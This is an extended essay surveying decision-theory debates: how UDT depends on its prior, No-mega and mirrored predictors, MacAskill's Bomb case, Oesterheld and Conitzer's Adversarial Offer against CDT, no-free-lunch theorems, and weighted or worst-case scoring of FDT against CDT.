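Nesov later suggested that the assumption might not even be necessary. If we say nothing about which No-megas exist, their incentives point in every direction, and they almost certainly cancel out. To see how close the cancellation must be, suppose that the agent also gives weight r to a mirror image of No-mega, which pays $10,000 to anyone who *would* pay Omega. Paying is now worth 4,950p + 10,000r and refusing is still worth 10,000q, so she should pay if

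q − r < 0.495p.

The weights on No-mega and its mirror image don't have to be equal, but No-mega's weight must exceed the other by less than about half the weight on Omega. If Omega has a probability of one in a million, and No-mega and its mirror image each have a probability of around one in a thousand, the latter two probabilities must match to within about one part in 2,000. Rough cancellation is enough only if the total weight on such beings is not much greater than the weight on Omega, or if there is some reason for the opposing weights to match closely.

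One commenter tried to supply such a reason. Every being that treats payers one way and refusers another has a dual, which treats them the opposite way. If each being is as likely as its dual, their expected payoffs cancel. Omega's would cancel too, but the commenter argued that Omega is far more likely than its dual, because the problem says that Omega is honest, and the dual would have to lie by introducing itself as Omega and then paying the people who would refuse.

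The user who invented Upsilon objected that honesty would then upset the balance between other beings and their duals too. The commenter answered that the problem includes no information about the others' honesty. A further difficulty is that the agent learns of Omega's honesty along with everything else about the encounter. If she has to judge policies by her prior from before the encounter, she can't use that fact to make Omega more likely than its dual unless the prior already favored honest beings. The commenter was also uneasy about the argument, because tiny leftover probabilities might still dominate when the stakes are high.

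Nesov accepts that an agent should refuse Omega if she knows that a No-mega like the one in the post is operating. He disagrees with the post only about cases where she doesn't know this.

### Why UDT is so sensitive to its prior

A commenter who thought the post was essentially right concluded from it that the prior matters much more for UDT than for CDT or EDT, because UDT might recommend almost anything in a given situation, depending on the prior. The commenter still thought it most useful to ask what UDT recommends when nothing else in the prior interferes, as long as people remember they are assuming this.

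The difference comes from what each agent does with possibilities that her observations have ruled out. A CDT or EDT agent drops them and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1, after which it no longer matters how unlikely her situation once seemed. A UDT agent keeps the ruled-out possibilities at their original weight, and they affect her choice whenever somebody in them would pay her for what she does in her actual situation.

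Suppose that an agent faces a choice in which option A is worth $100 more than option B, and that her prior probability of ever facing it was one in a million. Under her prior, the advantage of A has an expected value of a hundredth of a cent. Suppose she gave the same probability to a different world, where a being pays $10,000 to anyone who would choose B in this situation. Under her prior, that payment has an expected value of one cent. A UDT agent therefore chooses B, though she can see that she is not in the other world, while a CDT or EDT agent who knows which world she is in chooses A.

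The less likely a situation was, the more easily other considerations outweigh its stakes. The same commenter noticed this about decision problems in general, and it applies especially to stories about Omega.

Nesov replied that CDT and EDT also depend on their priors. A refrigerator might fall from the sky onto the experiment, but people leave such things out when they describe a problem for a CDT agent. The equivalent for UDT would be a funding agency that refuses to pay for the experiment unless the results are politically acceptable, when the agents inside the experiment know this and behave accordingly. He accepts that either could happen, but thinks it equally unreasonable to include either in a model. Although modelers do simplify in both cases, a CDT agent can look up, see no refrigerator, and stop worrying about it, while nothing a UDT agent sees inside the experiment reduces the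 agency's weight in her prior.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* generalizes No-mega with an example called Lizard World. An agent starts out giving equal odds to ending up on Earth and ending up among lizards, who value updating for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. She ends up on Earth. If the lizards' rewards are large enough, under UDT she will refuse every counterfactual mugger she meets there. Demski thinks this kind of interference is hard to avoid, because an agent needs a broad prior to learn what world she is in, and a broad prior gives some weight to many strange worlds.

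A commenter asked why this was a special problem for UDT, since an ordinary agent who updates might also start with a high probability that a god will reward her after death for never eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski replied that UDT has the problem "significantly worse", because a UDT agent has to contend with the god as well as the lizards and has fewer ways to deal with the lizards. One reason might be that the god has to belong to the world she is actually in, so he loses weight if her hypothesis about that world fails to predict what she sees, whereas Lizard World doesn't have to predict anything about Earth to keep its weight.

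Another commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* concluded that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn, because learning means eventually disregarding worlds the agent is not in. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* similarly treats UDT as an extreme case in which the demand for consistency may conflict with learning.

Demski considers a compromise he calls Eventual Learning. The agent follows UDT, but her prior is what she believed at some earlier time, which moves forward as she gets older. She is therefore updateless about recent events but eventually updates on them. If Omega came back every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss, she would pay at first and later stop, while an ordinary UDT agent would keep paying forever. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning. An imaginary critic in his post objects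 that such an agent will have a reason to rewrite herself to stop updating this way. Demski answers that this is a good reason only if she trusts her original prior, which may be full of nonsense.

Eventual Learning would give an agent a principled reason to disregard the toss but not what she knows about Omega, if Omega had been playing this game in her world for years. She would have learned about Omega long before the latest toss. She would also have stopped taking No-mega into account long ago, so she would pay. The drawback is that a policy of paying would have cost her $10,000 if No-mega had appeared instead, and her original prior may have made No-mega more likely than Omega. Eventual Learning also doesn't help the agent in Nesov's story, who meets Omega once and learns about the game and the toss at the same moment.

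## What a single test case can show without a prior

The anti-predictor objection is aimed at people who use test cases as contests, which is only one of three ways to use them:

- **A contest.** Followers of different theories face the same set-up, and the theory whose followers leave with the most money wins.
- **A counterexample.** The case states the facts, and readers judge which choice is rational given those facts. If a theory recommends a different choice, that counts against it, whoever ends up richer.
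- **An internal check.** The case leads a theory's followers into a choice that they themselves will recognize as a mistake.

We can learn little about a theory in general from a contest until we know how much weight the case deserves. A counterexample needs no such weighting, because a decision theory is supposed to give the right advice in every problem. One piece of bad advice refutes it, however rare the problem. An opponent can't cancel the counterexample by inventing another predictor, because the theory's advice in the first case would still be bad. But it is hard to get both sides to agree that the advice is bad.

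### Bomb

Much of the argument over FDT concerns a case called Bomb, from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in the left box only if it predicted she would take the right one. It errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. It left a note saying it had predicted she would take the right box. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will predict her choices again.

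CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes the left box, because if her decision procedure had output "left", the simulation would have done the same, there would be no bomb, and she would save $100. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this constraint, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each option would bring should take the option that brings the most utility. He anticipates the objection that nobody is ever completely certain of a fact about the world, and answers that a similar principle for near-certainty would be enough.

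In the comments under MacAskill's essay, Demski defends the FDT agent's choice as a good bet that happened to lose. Before the agent looks in the boxes, a policy of taking the left one gives her a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, while taking the right one costs her $100 for certain. Taking the left box is the better policy unless she would pay more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars to avoid that death. Demski compares someone who complains about the bomb to a gambler who has lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor.

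He also proposes that every decision problem in a thought experiment should include a definite account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do under that whole arrangement. In Bomb, agents who would take the left box almost never find a bomb there.

Neither side disputes these odds. Suppose someone described only what the agent can see: a box with a bomb in it and an empty box that costs $100. Demski points out that CDT and EDT agents would treat this as the same problem as Bomb, but an FDT agent would treat it as a very different one. Likewise, if the predictor erred one time in three, CDT and EDT agents would still pay the $100, and an FDT agent would now pay it too. The dispute is over whether odds that held before the agent looked should affect her choice once she has looked.

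Schwarz sides with the critics in a similar case, where an agent can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. He thinks she would be insane to refuse, while Yudkowsky and Soares think she would be irrational to pay. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. In a later comment he suggests testing theories across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, which is close to the opposite of Demski's rule. He thinks selfish CDT agents would generally do better on this test, but says he can't prove that his test is the more adequate one.

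So Bomb refutes FDT only for people who accept something like Guaranteed Payoffs. Those people don't need a prior over environments, but FDT's defenders do. Suppose that before looking, the agent also gave some weight to a relative of No-mega that pays $1,000 to anyone who would take the right box on seeing a bomb. If she thought this being was more than a tenth as likely as the predictor, the better policy would be to take the right box and pay the $100. Demski's defense works because he takes the prior from the story, which includes no such being.

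The original story also doesn't specify what the simulation saw when it chose, which one commenter asked about. If it saw an empty left box, it would have taken that box. An agent who finds a bomb would then know that the predictor had made one of its rare errors, and she should pay even according to UDT. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a forum post from July 2026, closes this gap by specifying that the predictor considered what she would do on seeing a bomb.

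The post then suggests that FDT addresses a different question from CDT and EDT. FDT identifies what an agent would have been wise to commit to, which may be irrational to do when the time comes. Taking the left box could then be irrational even though she should have committed to it. MacAskill makes a related complaint, that FDT is "not playing the same game as CDT or EDT". This reading protects FDT from Bomb, but it makes the theory more dependent on a prior, because how good a commitment is depends on which situations the agent is likely to meet.

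### What "the most utility" means

MacAskill objects that Yudkowsky and Soares use "gets the most utility" in several senses. Sometimes they mean what FDT agents earn, sometimes the average from facing one dilemma repeatedly, and sometimes expected utility, without saying when the agent forms the expectation. He doesn't make the stronger objection that the phrase has no meaning until someone specifies a world.

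He thinks they most often mean that FDT is the procedure that would earn an agent the most over her lifetime. He considers that claim meaningful, but says its truth "depends crucially on what the world is like". He imagines choosing a decision theory for his daughter. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she followed EDT, but if he knew she didn't have it, he would hope she followed CDT. In a world that burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would want her to follow anything else. He adds that the best procedure for a real person would be a collection of rough rules, because nobody could do the calculations these theories require.

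Demski's standard, expected utility under the agent's prior, makes the claim precise for UDT but also makes the claim true almost by definition. If someone doubts that an agent should still be using that prior, the standard gives them no reason to adopt UDT.

### A buyer who volunteers to lose money

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for a case that counts against CDT without comparing its followers to agents who end up with more money. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate. The buyer knows all this and has no source of randomness that the seller can't predict.

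Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities, before he decides, that the seller expected him to buy nothing, box 1 or box 2. Box 1 has money in it unless the seller expected him to buy it, so the probability that it is full is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 it is p₀ + p₁. The two add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box is at least 50% likely to be full. By CDT's calculation, buying that box is worth at least

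0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50,

and a CDT agent buys it. But whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that the seller foresaw it and left that box empty. On average he gets

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

An EDT agent expects this loss and buys nothing. The CDT agent expects it too as soon as he has paid, because his purchase is evidence that the box is empty.

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that any theory earns less than some rival in a problem that rewards the rival's followers, and cite Skalse on this point. They think a voluntary loss is different, because the buyer could have walked away with all his money. Suppose, in a variation on Skalse's boxes, that a seller charges $1 for a box and has put $3 in it only if XDT forbids buying it. If XDT does forbid it, XDT's followers keep their dollar, while a rival who buys the box makes $2. XDT's followers miss a profit but lose nothing, because nobody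 can take their money through an offer they refuse.

The other difference is practical. Anyone who can predict CDT agents has a financial incentive to make them an Adversarial Offer, whereas a defender of CDT might not care about Newcomb's problem because she never expects to face it. This incentive is a reason to give such sellers more weight in a prior, so the argument from it goes beyond what the case shows by itself.

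A CDT agent could still object that the $0.25 is only an expected loss, and that the two theories disagree about how to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier stage that produces a guaranteed loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. A CDT agent expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20, even though he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

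CDT's defenders can reply that agents often have good reason to see a choice differently at different times. A CDT agent stops wanting to bind herself to one-boxing once Newcomb's predictor has examined her, and an EDT agent stops once she has seen inside transparent boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the CDT agent has by then lost her influence over the contents of the box, and the EDT agent has learned what is inside. The seller has already made her prediction by Monday, and nothing comparable happens between then and Tuesday.

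EDT has a similar weakness. In Wells's coin toss, an EDT agent pays $2,000 to avoid seeing a light that she could have ignored. Unlike the CDT buyer, she can't refuse the game, but both agents pay to stop themselves from following their own theory later.

### How CDT's defenders can reply

The seller doesn't need to predict a CDT agent very accurately to make a profit, which weakens the objection that nobody could predict one well enough. A CDT agent always buys one of the boxes, so a seller who guessed at random would be right half the time. If she is right 55% of the time, she can profit by putting any amount between $2 and about $2.22 in the box she expects him to leave. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by predicting its human opponents' moves. It had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

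A buyer could choose between the boxes by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict, and gain $0.50 on average. But under ordinary CDT, tossing the coin is never strictly better than buying the box that seems more likely to be full. The seller could also watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes if she sees one. A CDT agent would then avoid the coin, buy a box and lose money as before.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that the argument uses the wrong version of CDT. In the argument, the buyer acts on the beliefs he held before deliberating, but Schwarz thinks an option must have the highest expected utility at the moment of choice. Buying box 1 fails this test because box 2 looks better once the buyer has settled on box 1. Buying nothing also fails, because both boxes then look full. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't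 foresee how the buyer will get out of his indecision, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay the $0.20. If she can foresee it, he has no stable choice. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is then intuitively better than buying a box, though he could understand someone saying that rationality gives no guidance.

Schwarz concedes a good deal in this reply, since he defends CDT but sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is the right choice. People on both sides would therefore reject the advice to buy a box. Newcomb's problem has produced no such agreement in more than fifty years.

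Other defenders could make CDT more cautious. In the Frustrater, a similar case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, an agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that hold $100 between them. If a predictor expected her to take one box, it put the $100 in the other. If it expected her to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. An ordinary CDT agent never takes the envelope, because whatever she believes about the prediction, at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, shows that a risk-averse CDT agent may take it. In his example, she gives a chance p of a better outcome the weight p². If she thinks it 50% likely that the predictor expected her to take the envelope, and 25% likely for each box, she values each box at $31.25, less than the $40 in the envelope.

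The same attitude to risk gives only limited help in the Adversarial Offer. A buyer who thinks each box is 50% likely to be full values a purchase at 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so he declines. But once he is sure that he will decline, he must think each box is at least 75% likely to be full, and so he values a purchase at about $0.69 or more. Solomon accepts a similar limit in the Frustrater, where an agent who is confident enough that the predictor expected her to take the envelope will prefer a box.

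Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest another way for the buyer to be cautious. He could consider several sets of probabilities, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is, and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. He would then buy nothing, and he could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

A CDT agent could also choose a plan for both days at once. *A plan-based causal decision theory* (Rothfus, 2022) proposes such a theory in response to a related problem of Spencer's. A buyer who compared plans would not pay the $0.20, because buying nothing on either day is certain to be better. But he would still buy a box in the original Adversarial Offer, where there is only one decision to make. Choosing by plan can also make an irrelevant earlier choice matter. If "follow the best plan" means the plan that CDT would have favored at the first decision,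 an agent who decided whether to eat a peppermint before the predictor examined her should one-box in Newcomb's problem, though she should two-box without that earlier decision.

CDT's defenders might also say that the seller has rigged the game. Schwarz says this about a case of Gallow's, in which an agent chooses one of three boxes and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next. If the predictor expected her to swap, her first box contains a debt of $100 and the next contains nothing. If it expected her to keep her box, that box contains nothing and the next contains $100. The next box is worth $100 more either way, so a CDT agent pays the $60. If the predictor is infallible, she always ends up $60 poorer, while an EDT agent keeps her box and breaks even. Schwarz replies that the predictor gave the CDT agent a worse first box than it gave the EDT agent.

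The reply is reasonable there, because a CDT agent holding a $100 debt saves $40 by swapping. It doesn't work for the Adversarial Offer, because a CDT agent who buys an empty box would have been $1 better off buying nothing, even with the contents of the boxes held fixed as CDT requires.

### Comparisons that need weights

People can make some comparisons between decision theories without a prior over environments. They can say that one theory gives bad advice in a case where another gives good advice, although this will persuade only those who judge the case the same way. They can compare two policies using the odds given in the problem. They can also say that orthodox CDT leads its followers to pay for a box they will soon regret buying, while EDT does not in the same problem.

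These cases don't show that one theory serves its followers better than another in general. The Adversarial Offer costs a CDT agent $0.25 on average, Wells's coin toss costs an EDT agent an avoidable $2,000, and an FDT agent can die in Bomb. To say which agent should expect to lose the most over a lifetime, we would need to know how often each is likely to face the problem that hurts her.

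## No-free-lunch theorems and scoring theories over many problems

Computer scientists face a similar difficulty when comparing general-purpose algorithms, because an algorithm that does well on some problems does badly on others. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that all algorithms do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. The theorems show how decision theories could tie, and which assumptions about weights would break the tie.

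### The theorems

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, considers programs that learn from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and then label new ones. He counts only errors on examples outside the training set, since a program could get the training examples right by memorizing them. Loosely speaking, for any two algorithms A and B, A has the lower expected error on as many possible true labellings as B does. This holds even if A uses cross-validation, choosing the method that does best on examples held back for testing, and B chooses the method that does worst. The result covers measures of error that treat all mistakes alike. Under other measures, such as squared error, Wolpert finds that some algorithms are better than others whatever the true labelling is.

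*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a simpler version. Suppose there are finitely many objects and |Y| possible labels, and every way of labelling the objects is equally likely. Then any algorithm will on average mislabel a fraction (|Y| − 1)/|Y| of the objects it has not seen, or half if there are two labels, because the labels it has seen carry no information about the rest. On this assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would give us no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow rather than a green one.

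Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, prove a similar theorem about search. A function f assigns one of finitely many values to each point in a finite space, and an algorithm inspects the points one at a time, never returning to a point, to find a high or low value. In the notation of Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, the theorem is that for any two algorithms a and b, any number of steps m, any performance measure c and any score k,

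Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b))).

Both sums run over all possible functions f. Y(f, m, a) is the list of values that algorithm a finds in m steps, and δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. Each side counts the functions on which one algorithm scores exactly k, and the two counts are always equal. Across all possible functions, an algorithm that climbs hills is therefore no better at finding the highest point than one that descends them.

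No-free-lunch theorems depend mainly on weighting all functions equally, but also on the space being finite. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that they hold only in a few extreme cases for functions on the real numbers.

### A proof with two buttons

A small example shows why the averages come out equal. An agent sees some evidence and then presses one of two buttons. Suppose that in some environment the left button pays x and the right button pays y. Pair this environment with another that shows her the same evidence but has the payoffs swapped:

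| | Left button | Right button | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | x | y | w |
| Swapped environment | y | x | w′ |

Suppose two environments look the same to an agent but have swapped payoffs. Pressing left gives her x in the first and y in the second, and pressing right gives her y in the first and x in the second. She cannot tell the environments apart, so her policy has her press the same button in both, and her total is x + y whichever button it is. If every environment has a swapped partner with the same weight, every policy has the same average payoff.

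An agent might know which of two buttons paid out yesterday. For every environment in which the same button pays out today, there is one in which the other button does, so pressing yesterday's winner does no better on average across these environments than avoiding it.

If the two weights differ, pressing left scores higher than pressing right by

(w − w′)(x − y).

So the better policy is the one that does well in the environment with more weight. With several pairs, the differences add up, and they may cancel even if no pair has equal weights.

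This proof assumes that the agent doesn't know which environment she is in. If she knew, she could press the better button in each. Decision theorists usually assume the agent knows the rules, so reversing a problem's payoffs does not always produce a problem that cancels it. For example, everyone who knows that Newcomb's predictor has reversed its rule takes both boxes, so that case doesn't offset FDT's lead in the original problem.

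All policies tie again if we allow every whole-policy problem, where the payoff may depend on anything the agent would do. Suppose we have a finite set of policies and include every possible way of assigning payoffs to them. Swapping the payoffs of any two policies turns each assignment into one that is also in the collection, so the two policies have the same average payoff. Even a policy of learning the rules and doing what they reward has no advantage, because some assignments reward agents who ignore the rules. Someone who counts every whole-policy problem as fair and weights them all equally therefore has no basis for preferring one policy to another.

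### Unequal weights

Igel and Toussaint prove that all search algorithms tie on every performance measure if and only if any two functions that take the same values equally often have equal weight. For example, if there are four boxes, the four ways to place one prize must have equal weight, but the ways to place two prizes can have a different weight. Weights chosen at random would meet this condition with probability zero.

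Wolpert and Macready point out that knowing the weights are unequal is not enough to choose an algorithm. They note that algorithms also tie when performance is averaged over all possible weightings instead of over all functions. So someone who is sure only that predictors and anti-predictors do not exactly balance can conclude that some policy probably does better, but not which one.

A simplicity prior assigns weights to problems without requiring detailed knowledge of them. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) uses a version in which a function's weight halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. The paper argues that if an unknown computer program generated the function, it is more natural to treat programs evenly than to treat functions evenly. Almost all functions are close to random, so weighting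 functions equally puts nearly all the weight on cases with no pattern to find. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the equal weighting "misguided" and absurd for real situations.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that learning algorithms do not all perform equally well under a simplicity prior. Suppose an algorithm has seen the labels, each 0 or 1, of all but a fixed number of objects. If every label so far is 1, it guesses 1 for the rest. The rule "everything is labelled 1" is so short that its prior weight stays above some fixed amount however many objects there are, while the weight of each rule that makes an exception for the last few objects shrinks towards zero. With enough objects, the algorithm's expected error is therefore below one half. They call this result "extremely weak" because it provides no method for doing much better than chance.

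For search, Everitt and colleagues show that a simplicity prior makes some algorithms better than others on average if the space is large enough. They also show that the expected number of points an algorithm must inspect to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the size of the space, so no algorithm can improve on random search by more than a constant factor. One reason is that some very simple functions are hard to search. For example, a function that is 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else can be described with little more than the position of that point, which takes about 20 bits in a space of a million points, but an algorithm can find the point only by luck.

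Another part of their proof resembles the anti-predictor objection. Given any computable search algorithm, a short program can simulate it on every possible function and output the one on which it does worst. That function's description is at most a fixed amount longer than the algorithm's, so its weight does not vanish as the space grows. A simplicity prior therefore always gives some weight to an environment built to defeat a given algorithm, but that weight may be tiny. Everitt and colleagues note that for a 100-bit algorithm, the constant in their bound is on the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and they warn against reading too much into the result.

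*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) defends the assumption of simplicity on empirical grounds. It argues that the learning problems people care about share a great deal of structure and that highly complex data are extremely uncommon in practice, so the theorem may not restrict machine learning. This seems a good reason to ignore the equal weighting of problems when choosing a learning algorithm. The argument helps little with Omega and its opposites, because nobody has a comparable collection of predictors to examine.

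### A weighted score for decision theories

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* applies these ideas to FDT and CDT. Its author thinks that once we allow predictors to deceive an agent's copy, or to pay people for their theory, any theory can win with a suitable choice of problem. The post's remedy is a prior, or equivalently a weight for each problem. A theory's score is then

S(T) = Σ wᵢ × uᵢ(T),

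where wᵢ is the weight of problem i, uᵢ(T) is what a follower of theory T earns in it, and the weights add up to 1. Wolpert and Macready describe an algorithm's performance in much the same way, as a measure of how well the algorithm is aligned with the prior over problems.

The post scores the theories on five problems. One is Newcomb's problem. Two others, Revenge and Apology, each involve a deceived copy; Revenge rewards people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, and Apology rewards people who would one-box. In each of the other two problems, a being pays the followers of one theory.

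| Problem | Weight | FDT | CDT | FDT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | N | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| Revenge | R | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Apology | A | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Pays CDT's followers | C | $0 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Pays FDT's followers | F | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Multiplying each lead by its weight and adding them up gives

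S(FDT) − S(CDT) = 999,000N + 1,000,000(A − R) + 1,000,000(F − C).

The post treats Revenge and Apology as mirror images, and does the same for the two beings that pay agents according to their decision theory. If the weights within each pair are equal, the last two terms are zero and FDT leads by $999,000N. With a weight of 20% on each problem, the lead is $199,800. FDT stays ahead for any positive weight on Newcomb's problem, however small.

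CDT can score higher than FDT when the problems have unequal weights. If Newcomb's problem has a weight of 10%, Revenge 25%, Apology 15%, and the other two 25% each, FDT scores $500,400 and CDT $500,500. If the beings that pay by theory cancel, CDT leads whenever Revenge's weight exceeds Apology's by more than 0.999 times the weight of Newcomb's problem. The less weight Newcomb's problem has, the more closely the weights of Revenge and Apology have to match for FDT to stay ahead. If Newcomb's problem has a weight of 0.1% and Revenge and Apology have about 25% each, CDT leads if Revenge's weight is just 0.4% larger than Apology's.

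Multiplying all the payoffs in a problem by ten has the same effect on the comparison between theories as giving the problem ten times the weight. A score over many problems therefore needs an assumption about how large the stakes usually are, as well as how often each problem arises.

### Whether mirrored problems deserve equal weights

The case for equal weights is that swapping "one-box" and "two-box" in the rule for Revenge gives the rule for Apology, and swapping the names of the theories likewise turns one rule in the other pair into its partner. Without evidence about which of these beings exist, it may seem arbitrary to favor one member of a pair over the other. The post argues similarly about ethics that someone could imagine invisible beings who enjoy it when we torture people, but she could just as easily imagine beings who hate it, so the two possibilities cancel out.

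A comment under the post gives an example that casts doubt on this reasoning, although the commenter uses it for a different purpose. An agent is told that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, but the payoffs are actually reversed. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT all choose A and get nothing. The commenter invents a rival, Bad Decision Theory, which always does the opposite of what CDT recommends, and its followers get $10. In the mirror image of this problem, the description is true. If the two problems had equal weights, Bad Decision Theory would score as well as CDT. Hardly anyone would accept that, because in our experience descriptions of simple choices are true far more often than they are exactly backwards. So mirroring alone does not justify equal weights, at least when we have evidence about how common the problems are. A defender of the reasoning would have to reply that we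 have no such evidence about Revenge and Apology.

It is also unclear which problems to pair. FDT leads by $999,000 in Newcomb's problem and CDT leads by $1,000,000 in Revenge, so these two could also be paired as mirror images, leaving Apology without a partner. FDT leads in the post's list partly because three of the five problems favor it and only two favor CDT. If we dropped Apology and weighted the other four problems at 25% each, CDT would lead by $250.

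Another fair problem cancels FDT's gain over CDT in Newcomb's problem, although the post's author would say that Newcomb's problem needs no such counterpart because it is fair and the copies of the agent in it are not deceived. The other problem is a version of drnickbone's first problem, in which Omega simulates an FDT agent whoever is playing, but with $999,000 in box A instead of $1,000. An FDT agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000, while a CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,999,000. The CDT agent's lead of $999,000 equals FDT's gain in Newcomb's problem. The post's rules may exclude this case, since they have predictors simulate the agent who is playing, but Yudkowsky and Soares's informal definition of fairness does not clearly exclude it.

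Another comment questions the table's figure of $1,000 for CDT in Newcomb's problem. Under the post's rules, the predictor simulates the agent perfectly, and she can't tell whether she is the original or the copy. Suppose a CDT agent thinks the two are equally likely and cares about the money the original gets. If she is the copy, taking one box *causes* the million to be there. One-boxing therefore has a 50% chance of gaining $1,000,000 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000, so CDT recommends it. The CDT and FDT agents would both leave with $1,000,000, and the first term in FDT's lead would disappear. The table's figure is correct only if the predictor works in some other way or the CDT agent is sure she is not the copy.

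### Problems that cannot be scored separately

The weighted score treats each payoff as a fixed number that we can look up before choosing the weights. FDT's payoffs are not always fixed in this way, because an FDT agent's choice in one problem can depend on the weights of the others, as the post's comments about a small Newcomb's problem and a large Revenge show.

The same thing happens with the problems in the table. The agent or her copy sees Newcomb's boxes in Newcomb's problem, Revenge and Apology. Suppose that the copy isn't certain which of the three it is in, and that an FDT agent chooses one response to the sight of the boxes. The two responses score as follows:

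- One-boxing scores 1,000,000N + 1,000R + 1,001,000A.
- Two-boxing scores 1,000N + 1,001,000R + 1,000A.

An FDT agent who knows the weights should one-box only if R − A is below 0.999N. Otherwise she should two-box, which earns her exactly what a CDT agent earns in all three problems. With the weights that put CDT $100 ahead, she would two-box and earn the same as CDT. Her lead over CDT in these three problems is therefore 999,000N + 1,000,000(A − R) or zero, whichever is greater.

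This helps FDT, but the comparison involves both the scorer's weights and the agent's, which she needs before she can decide what to do. In these three problems, an agent who chooses the policy that scores highest by her own weights can do worse than a CDT agent only if the two sets of weights differ. For example, if she thinks Revenge and Apology are equally likely, while the scorer still gives them 25% and 15%, she one-boxes and ends up $100 behind the CDT agent.

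The commenter who raised the difficulty concluded that the comparison works only if we fix a set of problems and their weights and give both to the decision theory. Another reader accepted this but asked why an agent should assume that her weights are accurate. The question matters to anyone who wants to use the score to argue for FDT, because an agent with accurate weights does well almost by definition, and it is harder to explain how she could come to have them.

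However, an agent's decisions don't affect what she gets from the two beings that pay her according to her decision theory. FDT agents with perfectly accurate weights would still do worse than CDT agents if C were much larger than F.

### Rankings that avoid weights

No theory dominates all others in every environment, but one might still dominate its rivals within a limited class of problems. Weights would then be unnecessary for that class. For example, FDT dominates CDT if the class contains only Newcomb's problem and simple choices between known sums of money.

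But this ranking disappears if we add drnickbone's problem, in which Omega simulates an FDT agent and box A holds the usual $1,000. CDT's followers do better by $1,000 in that problem, so neither theory dominates the other, even though FDT's followers are ahead by $999,000 in Newcomb's problem. In the framework of modal decision theories, every theory loses to a rival on some fair problem, so none can dominate all the others over the whole class of fair problems. Dominance doesn't specify which class to use, and it probably gives no ranking at all for most sizeable classes.

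People who know something about the weights can do better than this. If beings who pay agents according to their decision theory cancel out, and Revenge is no more likely than Apology, then FDT scores higher on the table's payoffs whatever the exact weights. Someone defending FDT only has to defend those two assumptions. An opponent would have to argue that the weight of Revenge exceeds that of Apology by nearly the whole weight of Newcomb's problem.

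Theories can also be compared by their worst cases. Wolpert and Macready note that their theorems allow this. Two algorithms can have the same average performance if the first sometimes beats the second by a wide margin and the second beats the first by small margins on many more functions. A cautious person might then prefer the first. Wolpert and Macready add that very little is known about such comparisons.

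Applied to decision theories, the idea is to find the largest amount by which each theory's followers fall short of their rivals in any one problem, often called worst-case regret, and prefer the theory for which that amount is smaller. The result again depends on which problems we include:

| Problems included | FDT's largest shortfall | CDT's largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem alone | $0 | $999,000 |
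| Newcomb's problem and drnickbone's, with $1,000 in box A | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| Newcomb's problem and Revenge | $1,000,000 | $999,000 |
| All five problems from the post | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

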